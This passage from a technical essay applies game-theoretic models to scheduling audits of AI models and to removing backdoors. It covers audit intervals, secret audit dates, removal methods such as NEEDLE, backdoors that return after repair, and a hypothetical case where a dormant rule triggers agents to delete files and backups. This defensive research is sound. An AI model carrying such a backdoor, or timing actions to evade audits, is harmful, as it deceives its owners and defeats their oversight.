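| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.858 |

At a cost ratio of 4, the attacker stays out under both schedules, and the owner gains because she needs fewer audits. In the simulation, she waited 24 steps and then about another 11 on average, for a mean interval of 35 steps, compared with 20 for the exponential schedule. For the example firm, facing an attacker with a move cost of 8 days, this means waiting 9.6 days and then another 4.4 on average. The firm would audit every 14 days on average instead of every 8, which would cut its audit bill from $12,500 a day to about $7,100.

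A guaranteed gap of 9.6 days between audits deters an attacker even though he needs only 8 days of control to break even on each attack. To use the whole gap, he would have to strike right after an audit, but he learns about audits only by attacking. If he could see audits without attacking, he would hold the model for 14 days after each attack, and the firm's benefit would be −0.14. The longer intervals are therefore safe only if the owner can keep her audits hidden.

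The results also come from a search over a limited range of schedules. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which renewal schedule is best against an adaptive attacker, so another might do better.

### One surprise inspection

An owner may be able to run only one audit in a given period. Problems like this are studied as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field's origin to arms control in the 1960s and describes its later spread to areas such as accounting and environmental surveillance.

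Diamond solved a version with hidden inspections in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982). Suppose a firm replaces its model at the end of every year, which removes any backdoor, and can carry out one perfect audit before then. The attacker picks one moment to plant a backdoor, without knowing whether the audit has already happened. The attacker wants the longest possible exposure, and the firm wants the shortest. The game ignores the cost of auditing and attacking.

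If the owner announces an audit in the middle of the year, the attacker can tamper with the model on the first day or right after the audit. Either way, he controls the model for half a year. Any other announced date gives him more than half a year with one of these two options.

Now suppose she keeps the date secret. Measure time x as a fraction of the year. Her best plan is to draw the date at random with the density

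h(x) = 1/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e,

where e is about 2.718. The audit then falls somewhere in the first 231 days of the year, with later days in this range more likely than earlier ones. To draw the date, she can take a random number u between 0 and 1 and audit at time 1 − e^(−u).

This density makes the attacker indifferent between all the days in that range. If he waits a short time dx, he loses dx of exposure. But there is a probability of h(x)dx that the audit takes place while he waits, in which case he can keep the model for the rest of the year, 1 − x. The gain from waiting equals the loss when

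(1 − x)h(x) = 1,

which gives the density above. His average exposure is therefore the same as if he struck on the first day, which is the average audit date, 1/e of a year or 134 days. If he strikes after day 231, less than 134 days remain.

Secrecy therefore reduces the worst-case average exposure from 183 days to 134, which is worth about $2.4 million to the example firm. An audit late in the year would be wasted, because replacing the model will soon remove the backdoor anyway. Diamond also solved the game for any fixed number of inspections, and the owner still needs only one random draw to set all the dates.

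*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends the single-inspection game to tests that make errors. If false alarms are very rare and the inspection detects a violation with probability q, the paper's formula gives a worst-case exposure of e^(−q) of the period, compared with 1/(1 + q) for the best announced date.

| Sensitivity (q) | Best announced date | Secret random date |
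|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 0.9 | 192 days | 148 days |
| 0.5 | 243 days | 221 days |
| 0.2 | 304 days | 299 days |

Keeping the audit date secret helps little if the test is poor. With q = 0.2, secrecy saves only five days, because the test will probably miss the backdoor no matter when the audit takes place.

In this game, a false alarm also reveals that the year's only audit has taken place, so an attacker who hasn't struck yet does so at once. Earlier calculations left out this effect, which is small. With q = 0.9, a false positive rate of 5% adds just over a day to the worst-case exposure. Still, the effect gives the owner a reason to investigate alarms discreetly and to keep some budget for a second audit after a false one.

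### Defenders that learn from past attacks

The schedules so far require the owner to know the attacker's move cost. She could instead use a program that learns from experience when to act. Oakley and Oprea built one, QFlip, using reinforcement learning. At each time step, QFlip either moves or waits, based on how long ago it last moved and when it last detected evidence of an opponent's move. It receives a reward for taking control and a penalty for moving when it is already in control. It uses these rewards and penalties to estimate the value of moving or waiting in each situation, and occasionally tries a random action.

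Oakley and Oprea prove that the program QFlip eventually learns the best reply to a periodic opponent, which is to move right after the opponent does. In one experiment, the opponent moved every 50 steps, and each move QFlip made subtracted 25 from its total benefit. The highest possible average benefit was 0.48 per step, and QFlip came close to it within 8,000 steps when it did little random exploration.

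They compared QFlip with Greedy, a strategy proposed by van Dijk and colleagues, which chooses each move to maximise the average benefit up to the next one. Greedy requires information about how the opponent draws the intervals between moves. Even so, QFlip's benefit was 5% to 50% higher against periodic opponents at most move costs, partly because Greedy sometimes stopped playing after its first moves. It was 15% higher against opponents who drew their intervals uniformly from a fixed range. Against exponential opponents, where a periodic schedule is the best reply, QFlip came close to the optimum but took much longer when move costs were high.

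A model's owner would rarely have enough data for this. In the fastest of these experiments, the opponent moved 160 times while the program learned. At one time step per day, 8,000 steps take 22 years. The most general version, which had no information about the type of opponent, ran for up to 10 million steps. The opponents never changed their strategy, whereas a real attacker may adapt to the owner's new schedule before she has learned his previous strategy. An attacker who can observe her audits can also use such a program.

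*PoolFlip* trains the defender in advance against a range of simulated attackers, so it doesn't have to learn while defending. Some attackers strike at regular intervals or in bursts, and others check whether they have lost control before striking again. In the game, checking who has control is a separate move from restoring it. In the main experiments, a player loses 1 point for checking and 2 for taking control, and earns 1 for each step in control.

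In games of 100 steps, the best trained defender averaged 31 points against the attackers it had trained on. A defender trained against one attacker after another scored 23, and the best simple rule scored 13.8. Programs that each specialised in a single attacker averaged 40. Against attacker variants not used in training, the best trained defender scored 32, and the one trained on attackers in sequence scored 14.

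The defender's results varied with the attacker's timing. All the periodic attackers in training struck every four steps. The defender scored 46 against a new attacker that struck every eight steps, but 30 against one that struck every six. It scored 4 against an attacker with unusually long bursts. The experiments covered only one resource and ran for 100 steps, which is short for a contest that may last years. When the researchers also trained the program against earlier versions of itself, it got worse at beating the simple attackers. Two versions playing each other reached a stalemate, in which both kept checking and retook control whenever they lost it.

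The best strategy in the game depended on the cost of a check. When a check cost a twentieth as much as taking control, the best simple rule was to check at every step and restore the model as soon as the attacker had taken over. An owner can come close to this when looking for replaced files, because comparing fingerprints every hour takes almost no computation. Random timing then matters much less. But no test for backdoors is as reliable as a check in the game, which always shows correctly who is in control.

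## When an audit misses or restoration fails

The example firm can deter its attacker by auditing slightly more often than every 20 days, or every 10 days if he can learn when the audits happen. Both figures come from FlipIt and depend on five of the game's premises:

- every move by the defender regains control;
- restoration removes the attacker's change completely;
- checking and restoring are a single action with a single price;
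- harm grows steadily for as long as the attacker is in control;
- the defender knows who her opponent is and what an attack costs him.

None of these is quite true of AI models. Sometimes the firm only needs to audit more often, but in other cases no audit interval is short enough.

### Audits that miss

In FlipIt, pressing the button always gives the player control, but an audit leads to restoration only if the test detects the compromise, which happens with probability q. The following calculation extends the game to such audits. It does not come from van Dijk and colleagues, and it assumes that misses are independent.

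With audits every D days, an attack at a random moment gives the attacker D(1/q − 1/2) days of control on average, by the earlier exposure formula. Attacking doesn't pay if this is less than the cost of an attack, k1, which means that

D < 2q·k1 / (2 − q).

Attacking more often doesn't help him, because an attack gains him nothing while he is still in control.

If he can see the audits, he strikes right after the one that removed him and holds the model for D/q days on average. The owner then has to keep D below q·k1. For the example firm, with k0 = 2 and k1 = 10, the longest deterring intervals are:

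| Sensitivity (q) | Attacker without feedback | Firm's benefit | Attacker who strikes after an audit | Firm's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 0.90 | 10 days | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 16.4 days | 0.88 | 9 days | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 days | 0.70 | 5 days | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 days | 0.10 | 2 days | 0 |

Against an attacker without feedback, halving the test's sensitivity q from 1 to 0.5 cuts the audit interval to a third and raises the cost of auditing from $5,000 to $15,000 a day. If q is below about 0.18, deterrence would cost the firm more than the model is worth. The difference between the two kinds of attacker also shrinks as q falls, because most of the exposure then comes from audits that miss, and knowing the audit dates doesn't make a miss more likely.

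The formulas fail for a backdoor that the test can never detect. For that backdoor, q is 0, so the interval between audits needed to deter an attacker is also 0, and an attacker who knows the test can't detect his backdoor can ignore the audit schedule.

The attacker may also be willing to gamble. Suppose the test can't detect a tenth of backdoors, he can't tell which, and an undetectable one would last a year. Even if the firm caught all the others immediately, he could expect 36.5 days of control, when 10 would be enough to justify the attack. To deter him, the firm would have to reduce the undetectable share below 2.7% or replace the model with an independently built one every 100 days.

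An owner can undo a compromise without detecting it. In the game FlipIt, the defender retakes control without first checking whether she has lost it, and reloading signed weights every night works the same way. This nearly always fixes replaced files. If the backdoor is inside the signed weights, however, reloading them restores it too, so the owner needs a restoration method that works on backdoors nobody has found.

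### Rolling back

Reloading an earlier checkpoint is the cheapest way to restore a model, but it fails if the backdoor is older than the oldest checkpoint the firm kept. How long the firm needs to keep checkpoints depends on how likely its audits are to detect the backdoor. Suppose it audits every 30 days with a detection probability of q = 0.5, again with independent misses, and keeps the checkpoints of the last 90 days. There is a 12.5% chance that the first three audits after an attack all miss it, and by then every checkpoint the firm still has contains the backdoor. To reduce that chance below 1%, the firm would have to keep checkpoints for 210 days, or for 630 days if q = 0.2. Storage costs little, since eight monthly copies of a model with 24 billion weights take up less than 400 gigabytes.

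A firm can't remove a backdoor by restoring an earlier checkpoint if poisoned pre-training data put the backdoor in every checkpoint, or if the firm started from someone else's published model and has no earlier checkpoints.

The source of the hidden behaviour may also be outside the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an AI agent can carry a dormant instruction in its long-term memory, in an add-on that gives it a new skill, or in its configuration. Replacing the model leaves such an instruction in place, and restoring a backup of the agent's memory may bring it back. To be sure of removing it, the owner has to restore everything the agent reads when it starts work, as well as its weights.

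### Retraining

Retraining the model from scratch removes a backdoor only if the poisoned data are gone, because the new model can otherwise learn the same behaviour. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggest that an incomplete clean-up may not be enough. The owner also has to find the documents. Signed records of each training run help once she knows which dataset is at fault, but Draganov and colleagues found that no inspection of the data reliably stopped their attack. She could instead drop the whole dataset, but the model would lose some of its abilities.

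FlipIt also treats restoration as instant. If retraining takes 60 days and the firm keeps the compromised model in service meanwhile, it loses another $3 million at $50,000 a day, plus the cost of retraining. Taking the model offline avoids that loss but leaves customers without the service.

A firm that only fine-tuned a public model can afford to repeat the fine-tuning. This works if the attacker poisoned the firm's own examples, but not if the public model was already compromised.

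### Removing the backdoor from the weights

The remaining option is to repair the compromised model. An obvious method is to train it further on good examples, but *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made researchers doubt that this was enough. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that a backdoor can persist through safety training.

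Later methods, such as *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), do better. *Lethe* trains a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merges its weights with those of the compromised model to dilute the backdoor. It also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. In tests with five language models and eight kinds of attack, this cut the attacks' success rate by 98% in the best case.

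Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for words that act like a trigger, identify the parts of the network that respond to them and switch those parts off. On six open models, this cut the backdoor's success rate by more than 95%, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. The method changed 0.1% of the models' neurons (their processing units) and kept about 97% of their normal performance.

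Neither method requires the owner to know the trigger. But each team tested its own method, and results can change when someone else runs the test. Kim and colleagues compared five methods, including their own, on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights each. They gave each model six backdoors, combining two types of trigger with three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing a request and inserting a secret key into computer code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over the six backdoors.

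| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| The same, with the trigger added to the examples | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% | 28% |
| CROW | No | 5% | 63% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

BD-VAX compares clean and backdoored variants of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes the model. CROW is a form of fine-tuning that trains neighbouring layers to process text in similar ways. It almost removed the backdoors from Gemma, but the model's performance fell by about 15% and the rate at which it answered harmful requests rose by 20 percentage points.

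Results also varied widely between backdoors, so an owner who has one backdoor to remove can't rely on the averages. For plain fine-tuning, the results for the six backdoors had a standard deviation of more than 40 points, so it probably removed some backdoors and had little effect on others.

NEEDLE, the method Kim and colleagues propose, edits the weights directly. They average the model's internal activity over requests with the trigger and over requests without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction b, scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor. If W is a table of weights that writes to the model's internal activity, the simplest edit is

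W′ = W − b(bᵀW),

which makes bᵀW′ equal to zero, so this part of the model can no longer write anything in the backdoor's direction.

The edit is difficult because the same direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. For one of the insult backdoors, the simple edit increased the rate at which the model answered harmful requests by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions while it edits, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely from both models. It did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, where up to 15.5% of attacks still worked, because those refusals resemble the ones the model should keep.

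NEEDLE works only after someone has found the trigger. The owner could then also block the trigger from reaching the model, but Li and colleagues found that other words could set off the backdoors in their models, so blocking one phrase may not be enough.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tries to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. The defender installs a harmless backdoor of her own to displace the unknown one, then trains the model to forget hers. Over 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. With up to four backdoors installed together, the first step erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor from such a group also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also tries to remove unknown backdoors using a known one.

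### Backdoors that come back

A model that no longer responds to the trigger may still contain traces of the backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied this in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that hold the changes from fine-tuning. Removing the main direction in which an added phrase changed the adapter's output reduced the attack's success rate from 60.4% to zero. They didn't need the trigger to do this, because a polite ending such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction.

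In one study, researchers repaired backdoored models and then trained them on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the backdoor again worked 92% to 100% of the time with most of the existing repair methods tested, and after two passes it worked 100% of the time with all of them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that a backdoor similarly returned after training on 50 poisoned examples in a model that handles both images and text, though it returned more slowly with the repair method the paper proposes.

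These relapses give an attacker only a small advantage. In Fu and Gao's experiment, a clean model with no backdoor to revive also reached 100% after the second pass, so the traces saved the attacker one pass through five examples. He still needed to get poisoned examples into the model's training, and anyone who can do that can compromise a clean model almost as easily. The experiments don't show a removed backdoor returning without new poison. An owner who continues to train her model on outside data should therefore audit it again after each round of training.

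With Fu and Gao's improved repair, the success rate was zero after the first pass and about 43% after the second, so the repaired model was harder to poison than a clean one. They tested small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights.

Unreliable restoration shortens the deterring interval just as an unreliable test does. If restoration succeeds with probability s, an audit ends a compromise with probability q × s, so q × s replaces q in the formulas. With q = 0.9 and s = 0.56, the product is about 0.5, and the firm is back to auditing every 6.7 days. This again assumes that attempts are independent, but a backdoor that resists a method once will probably resist it the next time.

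An owner who has found a backdoor's trigger can test the repair by entering the trigger and checking whether it still works. If it does, she can try a different method, go back to an older checkpoint or, in the worst case, switch to another supplier's model. Recovering from the failed repair takes time and money, but because she noticed the failure, she isn't left with false confidence in the model. However, her test covers only the trigger she knows, and the attacker may have planted a second one.

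### Checking before restoring

Each move in FlipIt costs the same whether or not the attacker was in control. In practice, an owner can check first and restore only if she finds something. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) adds this option to the game.

Let u0 be the cost of a check and k0 now the cost of restoration alone, both in days of control. If the owner checks α0 times a day, which is at least as often as the attacker's α1 attacks, her benefit with perfect checks is

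β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − u0α0 − k0α1.

The last term depends on the attacker's rate because the defender restores the model only after the attacker has taken it over. If she restores without checking, her restoration cost is k0α0 and she has no checking cost.

Pham and Cid show that the owner never prefers to restore blindly if a check costs at most a quarter as much as a restoration, and never prefers to check if it costs at least as much as a restoration. Between those limits, checking is better if the attacker's move rate, α1, is at most 2(√k0 − √u0)²/k0², where k0 is the cost of a restoration and u0 is the cost of a check.

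Suppose the firm's $100,000 audit consists of a $10,000 check and a $90,000 restoration, so that u0 = 0.2 and k0 = 1.8. If attacks come every 100 days, the firm does best to check every 6.3 days, for a benefit of 0.92. Without checks, it would do best to restore the model every 19 days, for a benefit of 0.81.

Separating checks from restorations helps even more with deterrence. If nobody attacks, the firm never pays for a restoration, so checking every 19 days costs about $530 a day instead of $5,300. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.5 and its misses are independent, the firm can check every 6.6 days for about $1,500 a day, compared with $15,000 when every audit includes a restoration. FlipIt uses a single price for both actions, which makes deterrence look too expensive for an owner whose checks are cheap. Such an owner can make up for a mediocre test by running it more often, as long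 as its misses don't repeat.

The attacker can check too, for example by sending a request that contains his trigger. Pham and Cid's formula for the audit rate that keeps him out fills the gap between the two cases in the FlipIt calculations. For an attacker with k1 = 10 and perfect audits, it gives these intervals:

| Cost of the attacker's check | Longest deterring interval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 days |
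| 1 day of control | 15.6 days |
| 2.5 days or more | 20 days |

An owner can audit less often if she makes backdoors riskier to test by keeping and searching her customers' requests. When the owner and the attacker both check before moving, though, the game has no equilibrium in fixed rates. A player who is already faster than the opponent gains no extra restorations from extra checks, so each has a reason to change pace. Pham and Cid conclude that a defender has to keep watching how often attacks occur and adjust.

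They also consider checks that miss. They assume no false alarms, and that a missed compromise stays missed until the attacker next does something with the model. This is a harsher assumption than independent misses. The owner's benefit becomes

β0 = q(1 − α1/(2α0)) − u0α0 − q·k0α1.

If the attacker breaks in once and then leaves the model alone, α1 is practically zero, and the owner's share of control is q however often she checks. With q = 0.9, the attacker can expect to hold the model 10% of the time indefinitely after a single attack. No checking rate deters him, but checking at an interval of just over 16 days would if misses were independent. Pham and Cid's assumption is more realistic than independence for a fixed test on unchanged weights.

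Where blind restoration works, it solves this problem because it also removes tampering that the check would have missed. With the firm's costs and q = 0.9, restoring without checking is the better choice under the formula when attacks are rarer than about one every 134 days. For signed weights, this means reloading them regularly even if every check comes back clean.

The equivalent for a backdoor inside the signed weights would be to run a removal method on every release. This is practical only if the method doesn't damage clean models. *Plato's Form* (2026) found that clean models kept their normal performance after its method was applied, and Chen and colleagues report the same for theirs. But a routine treatment has to work without the trigger, and the methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison that don't need it left between 5% and 69% of attacks working.

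Restoring the model also leaves open the route the attacker used. In another version of the game, the defender spends extra money at each recovery to make the next attack more expensive. If every dollar adds the same amount to the attacker's cost, Pham and Cid find that the defender should spend enough after the first attack to make a second one unprofitable. If each recovery can raise his cost by only a limited amount, the attacker will succeed several times before he gives up. For example, an attacker who gains a net 5 days from his first attack, and whose cost rises by at most 2 days each time, will succeed at least three times.

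### Damage in a single use

FlipIt penalizes the defender for each day that the attacker is in control. This scoring fits an attacker who copies customers' data every day, but other attackers need to use the backdoor only once.

Matsuoka describes an imagined company that runs the same AI agent on its developers' laptops, its build servers and its cloud accounts. A popular add-on, or a memory that the agents share, contains a dormant rule. The agents behave normally for months, until a routine email contains the combination of topics that activates the rule. Every agent with the necessary permissions then deletes the files, stored versions and backups it can reach. FlipIt's scoring would count each of these days equally, even though all the damage happens on one of them.

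Experiments and incidents have shown parts of this scenario separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of a complete case up to 5 August 2026. The scenario remains hypothetical, but it shows why minimising the average exposure time can be the wrong goal.

If an attacker can use a backdoor as soon as they plant it, an audit can only reveal the attack afterwards. Audits can prevent the attack if the attacker has to wait w days between planting the backdoor and using it. If w is no longer than the audit interval, D, and each audit has probability q of detecting a backdoor, the probability of catching it in time is q·w/D. For example, if the attacker needs 5 days, perfect audits every 20 days stop one attack in four.

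To deter the attacker, the owner has to keep the attack's chance of success below its cost divided by its payoff. If the payoff is three times the cost, she needs to audit more often than every 7.5 days with a perfect test, and more often than every 3 days with q = 0.5 and independent misses. Audits before a release are especially valuable against poisoned training data, which can't do damage until the model is in service.

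Some attackers have to wait much longer before using a backdoor. A government that plants one for use in a future crisis needs it to survive every audit until then. If misses are independent, the backdoor has only a 0.5% chance of surviving 24 monthly audits, even when the test's sensitivity is just 0.2. But if there are some backdoors the test cannot detect, and they make up a tenth of the total, at least 10% survive. The government could also wait to plant the backdoor until the crisis is near, so that it would face fewer audits.

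The best reply to the objection is to limit what one use of a backdoor can do. Matsuoka recommends controls outside the model that decide which actions an agent may take, backups that agents can't alter, records of where the agents' stored instructions came from, and barriers that stop one agent from infecting others. With these in place, an attacker has to use the backdoor many times to do the same harm, so exposure time becomes a reasonable measure again.

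The daily harm from a compromise can also grow, as with the coding assistant whose flawed code spread through other software for nine months. Suppose each day of compromise costs the firm $5,000 more than the day before. A compromise of T days then costs about $2,500 × T², so doubling the audit interval quadruples the average loss. With a perfect test and one compromise expected in 1,000 days, the cheapest interval falls from 63 days to 39.

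### Changing stakes

A day of control may be worth more in some weeks than in others. A model that writes code for a bank is a more attractive target just before the bank updates its payment system. Banik and Bopardikar (2022), in *FlipDyn*, note that work on FlipIt had mostly treated the payoff as constant. They designed a game for computer-controlled physical systems, such as those in factories or power grids, in which the stakes and costs of a takeover depend on the system's changing condition.

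At each step, both players decide whether to pay for a move. Let d be the cost of a move for the defender and a the cost for the attacker, both at the current moment. Let G be the difference that losing control would make to the defender's expected costs from the next step on. If G is larger than both d and a, each player's best plan is to move with a certain probability. While the defender is in control, these probabilities are

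1 − a/G for the defender, and d/G for the attacker.

With d = 2, a = 10 and G = 20, the defender moves 50% of the time and the attacker 10%. If the stakes rise to G = 100, the defender moves 90% of the time and the attacker 2%. Attacks become rarer when there is more to gain because the defender is more likely to be ready for them.

These probabilities don't translate directly into an audit schedule. In FlipDyn, both players' plans depend on who is in control, so the takeover is not hidden. The defender can also block an attack as it happens, because control doesn't change if both players move at once, whereas an audit only ends an attack that has already succeeded. An owner can still apply the game's principle of auditing more often when control of the model matters more. She should judge how much it matters by what the attacker could do next as well as by current losses.

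### Unknown opponents

FlipIt's two players know each other's costs, but the owner of a model may not know whether her opponent has help from inside the company. *BG-FlipIn* deals with this uncertainty by distinguishing three types of insider. A malicious insider steals for his own benefit, a corrupt one works for the attacker for payment, and an inadvertent one causes leaks by mistake, for example by clicking a link in a phishing email. The defender knows how likely each type is, but not which one she faces.

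In this game, the insider drains a share of the resource's value while the defender holds it. He never takes control, and her moves don't stop him. Suppose a corrupt insider at the example firm drains a quarter of the model's value. At equilibrium, the firm still audits every 20 days, but attacks come every 75 days instead of every 100, and the firm's benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.55. If he drained 80% or more, the firm would have no benefit left.

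When the insider is malicious, the defender can sometimes do better if her own moves become more expensive. The outside attacker then strikes more often at equilibrium, so the defender holds the resource less of the time. That leaves less for the insider to steal, and he may decide that stealing isn't worth the effort. This result follows from how the game measures the insider's gain, and it doesn't give firms a reason to make their audits more expensive.

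The paper compares a strategy based on the probabilities of three types of opponent with strategies designed for a single type. In 100 simulated games, the first strategy did better each time, but only for costs within a certain range. It also requires the defender to know the probabilities, and no AI company has enough recorded cases to estimate them, so a defender who is unsure of the opponent's type will be unsure of the probabilities too. The game leaves out insiders who act from revenge, because their behaviour is hard to model. An employee who wants to hurt the company regardless of the consequences for himself won't be deterred.

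For attackers who do weigh costs, the owner needs only a lower bound on k1, because an interval short enough to deter an attacker with a move cost of 5 days also deters any attacker with a higher one. The owner has to set this bound cautiously, because errors in k1 and q multiply. An owner who believes that k1 is 10 and q is 0.9 will audit about every 16 days. If the true values are 8 and 0.7, the longest interval that deters an attacker without feedback is 8.6 days, so two moderate errors have made the owner's interval almost twice as long as it should be.

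## Dividing a limited audit budget

So far, the example firm has had only one thing to audit. A larger developer buys training data from several suppliers, keeps hundreds of checkpoints and serves copies of its model from many machines. It can't search all of these for tampering every 20 days, so it has to decide what to audit as well as when. The best way to divide the budget depends on how many of these parts an attacker needs to tamper with.

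### All of the parts, or any one of them

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath et al., 2014) extends FlipIt, a game of hidden takeover, to several resources, each with its own move costs. In the AND version, the attacker controls the system only while holding every resource, whereas in the OR version one is enough.

Suppose the example firm protects its checkpoints with two signing keys and replaces each key every 20 days, and an attacker steals both keys at a random moment. The table shows the average number of days he can sign his own checkpoints when the system requires both signatures (AND) and when it accepts either one (OR).

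| When the firm replaces the keys | He needs both keys | He needs either key |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | 10 days | 10 days |
| On unrelated dates | 6.7 days | 13.3 days |
| Alternately, 10 days apart | 5 days | 15 days |

The firm replaces the same number of keys in every row. If the attacker needs both keys, the first replacement stops him, so the firm should spread the dates out. If either key is enough, he can continue until the firm has replaced both, so it should replace them together. Laszka and colleagues likewise recommend replacing cryptographic keys in general independently in the AND version and at the same time in the OR version.

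The effect grows with the number of resources. Suppose that both sides use exponential schedules in the AND version, and that the attacker always strikes every resource at once, at rate α1. If the defender moves on each resource independently, his share of control is

α1 / (α1 + the sum of her rates on all the resources).

If she moves on all of them at once, a single rate replaces the sum. With three resources and all rates equal, he is in control 25% of the time if she moves on each resource separately and 50% if she moves on all three at once.

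Spreading the dates out doesn't help against an attacker who can see the replacements, because he steals each new key as soon as it appears.

The two versions also differ in which resource should get more of the budget. Laszka and colleagues calculated an AND example in which one resource takes the attacker twice as much effort to take over as the other. With a fixed budget and regular intervals, the defender did best to restore the harder resource 3.4 times as often as the easier one, because she can keep him out by holding only one, and the one that is harder to take over is easier to defend. In the OR version, he can go for the easier one, so she has to defend both. By the FlipIt formula for an attacker without feedback, the audit interval for each resource has to be shorter than twice his move cost. If his move costs are 10 days for the harder resource and 5 for the easier one, the firm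 has to audit the harder one more than once every 20 days and the easier one more than once every 10, so the easier one gets twice as many audits.

These schedules are the best ones against an attacker who knows the defender's plan but not the audit dates. Laszka and colleagues searched for an equilibrium by letting each side respond to the other in turn, but the strategies usually cycled, which suggests that no equilibrium exists in those cases.

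### Copies, data sources and suppliers

A model served from many copies is usually closer to the OR version. An attacker who replaces the weights on one of 20 servers controls a twentieth of the answers, which may be enough. A full audit of every copy would cost the example firm $2 million. Because the copies are supposed to be identical, the firm can instead audit the signed weights once and compare each server's fingerprint with the fingerprint of those weights. At $5 a comparison, hourly checks of all 20 servers cost $2,400 a day.

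The firm can also make the attacker's task more like the AND version. For a risky action, such as a change to a payment system, it could send the same request to two servers and go ahead only if their answers match. An attacker who replaces weights would then have to compromise both servers. But if the backdoor is in the signed weights, both servers will give the same wrong answer. To guard against that, the second model has to come from a different supplier.

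Whether adding data suppliers raises the risk of poisoning depends on the attack. In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the number needed hardly changed with the amount of clean text. A single bad source could supply that many, so each new supplier gives the attacker another way in. If each of ten suppliers has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 18%. The success of the attack that Draganov and colleagues studied depended instead on the share of poisoned examples. An attacker who controls one small supplier among many would have too little data for that attack and would need several suppliers at once.

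Neither version covers an attacker who needs several sources but not all of them. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* mentions later work on FlipThem that uses a threshold for this case.

### Limited budgets on both sides

That paper's own 2015 game covers systems whose parts ("nodes") are independent, such as several models that do unrelated jobs. Each node has its own value per day. The defender can restore a limited number of nodes per day, and the attacker can work on a limited number at a time. Attacks take time to succeed. The attacker sees every restoration, but the defender learns nothing about the attacker's moves.

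If the defender restores a node at regular intervals, the attacker's best reply is either to start a new attack immediately or to leave the node alone until the next restoration. A restoration therefore protects a node under constant attack only for as long as the next attack takes. If the node is worth r dollars a day to the defender, an attack takes a days and a restoration costs C, each restoration gains her

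r × a − C.

Suppose a firm has a customer-service model worth $50,000 a day and a coding model worth $20,000 a day. After a restoration, the attacker needs one day to retake the customer-service model and ten days to retake the coding model. Restoring either model costs $100,000. A restoration prevents $50,000 of losses on the customer-service model and $200,000 on the coding model, so the firm should restore only the coding model, even though it is worth less per day. The paper proves that the defender's priorities at any equilibrium follow this order, and nodes far enough down the list may get no protection. For the customer-service model, the firm would do better to spend its money on slowing attacks than on restorations.

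The defender's best plan also depends on the attacker's budget. In one example, five nodes differ only in value, and the defender announces her plan in advance. If the attacker has few resources, she does best to protect all five. As his budget grows, she does better to give up the least valuable nodes and restore the others more often. In the two-node examples, she always did better by announcing her plan than in the equilibrium without an announcement.

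### Random audits of two pipelines

The games above assume regular restorations. An owner who can run only one audit can also choose its target at random. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a probability of protecting each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which targets are actually protected, and picks one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols, as Kim, Choo and colleagues recount in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026).

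Suppose a developer has two training pipelines and can audit one of them each month. A compromise that escapes the audit is worth 9 to the attacker in the first pipeline and 3 in the second. If she audits the pipeline he chose, she finds the compromise and he gets nothing. Let c be the probability that she audits the first. He can then expect

9(1 − c) from the first pipeline and 3c from the second.

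The attacker picks the pipeline with the larger expected gain, so the auditor makes the two gains equal, which gives c = 0.75. She audits the first pipeline with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and he gets 2.25 either way. If she always audited the first pipeline, he would attack the second and get 3. If she chose by tossing a coin, he would attack the first and get 4.5 on average.

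Here the audit probabilities are proportional to the pipelines' values, but this works only with two targets. If a third pipeline were worth less than 2.25 to the attacker, the auditor shouldn't audit it, because the attacker would already expect more from attacking either of the other two. If it were worth 4, the best audit probabilities would be about 68%, 4% and 28% for the first, second and third pipelines.

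Attacking may also reduce his payoff. If the reduction is 2, she can deter him by auditing the first pipeline with probability just above 7/9 and the second with probability just above 1/3. That adds up to about 1.11 audits a month, so she would need slightly more than one extra audit every nine months.

The example assumes that the developer loses what the attacker gains. If a compromise of the second pipeline would hurt her far more than it benefits him, she can steer him away from it. With audit probabilities of 0.74 for the first pipeline and 0.26 for the second, he expects 2.34 from the first and 2.22 from the second, so he chooses the first. This works only if the attacker knows the probabilities precisely and cares about a difference of 0.12.

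### A proposal for auditing training data

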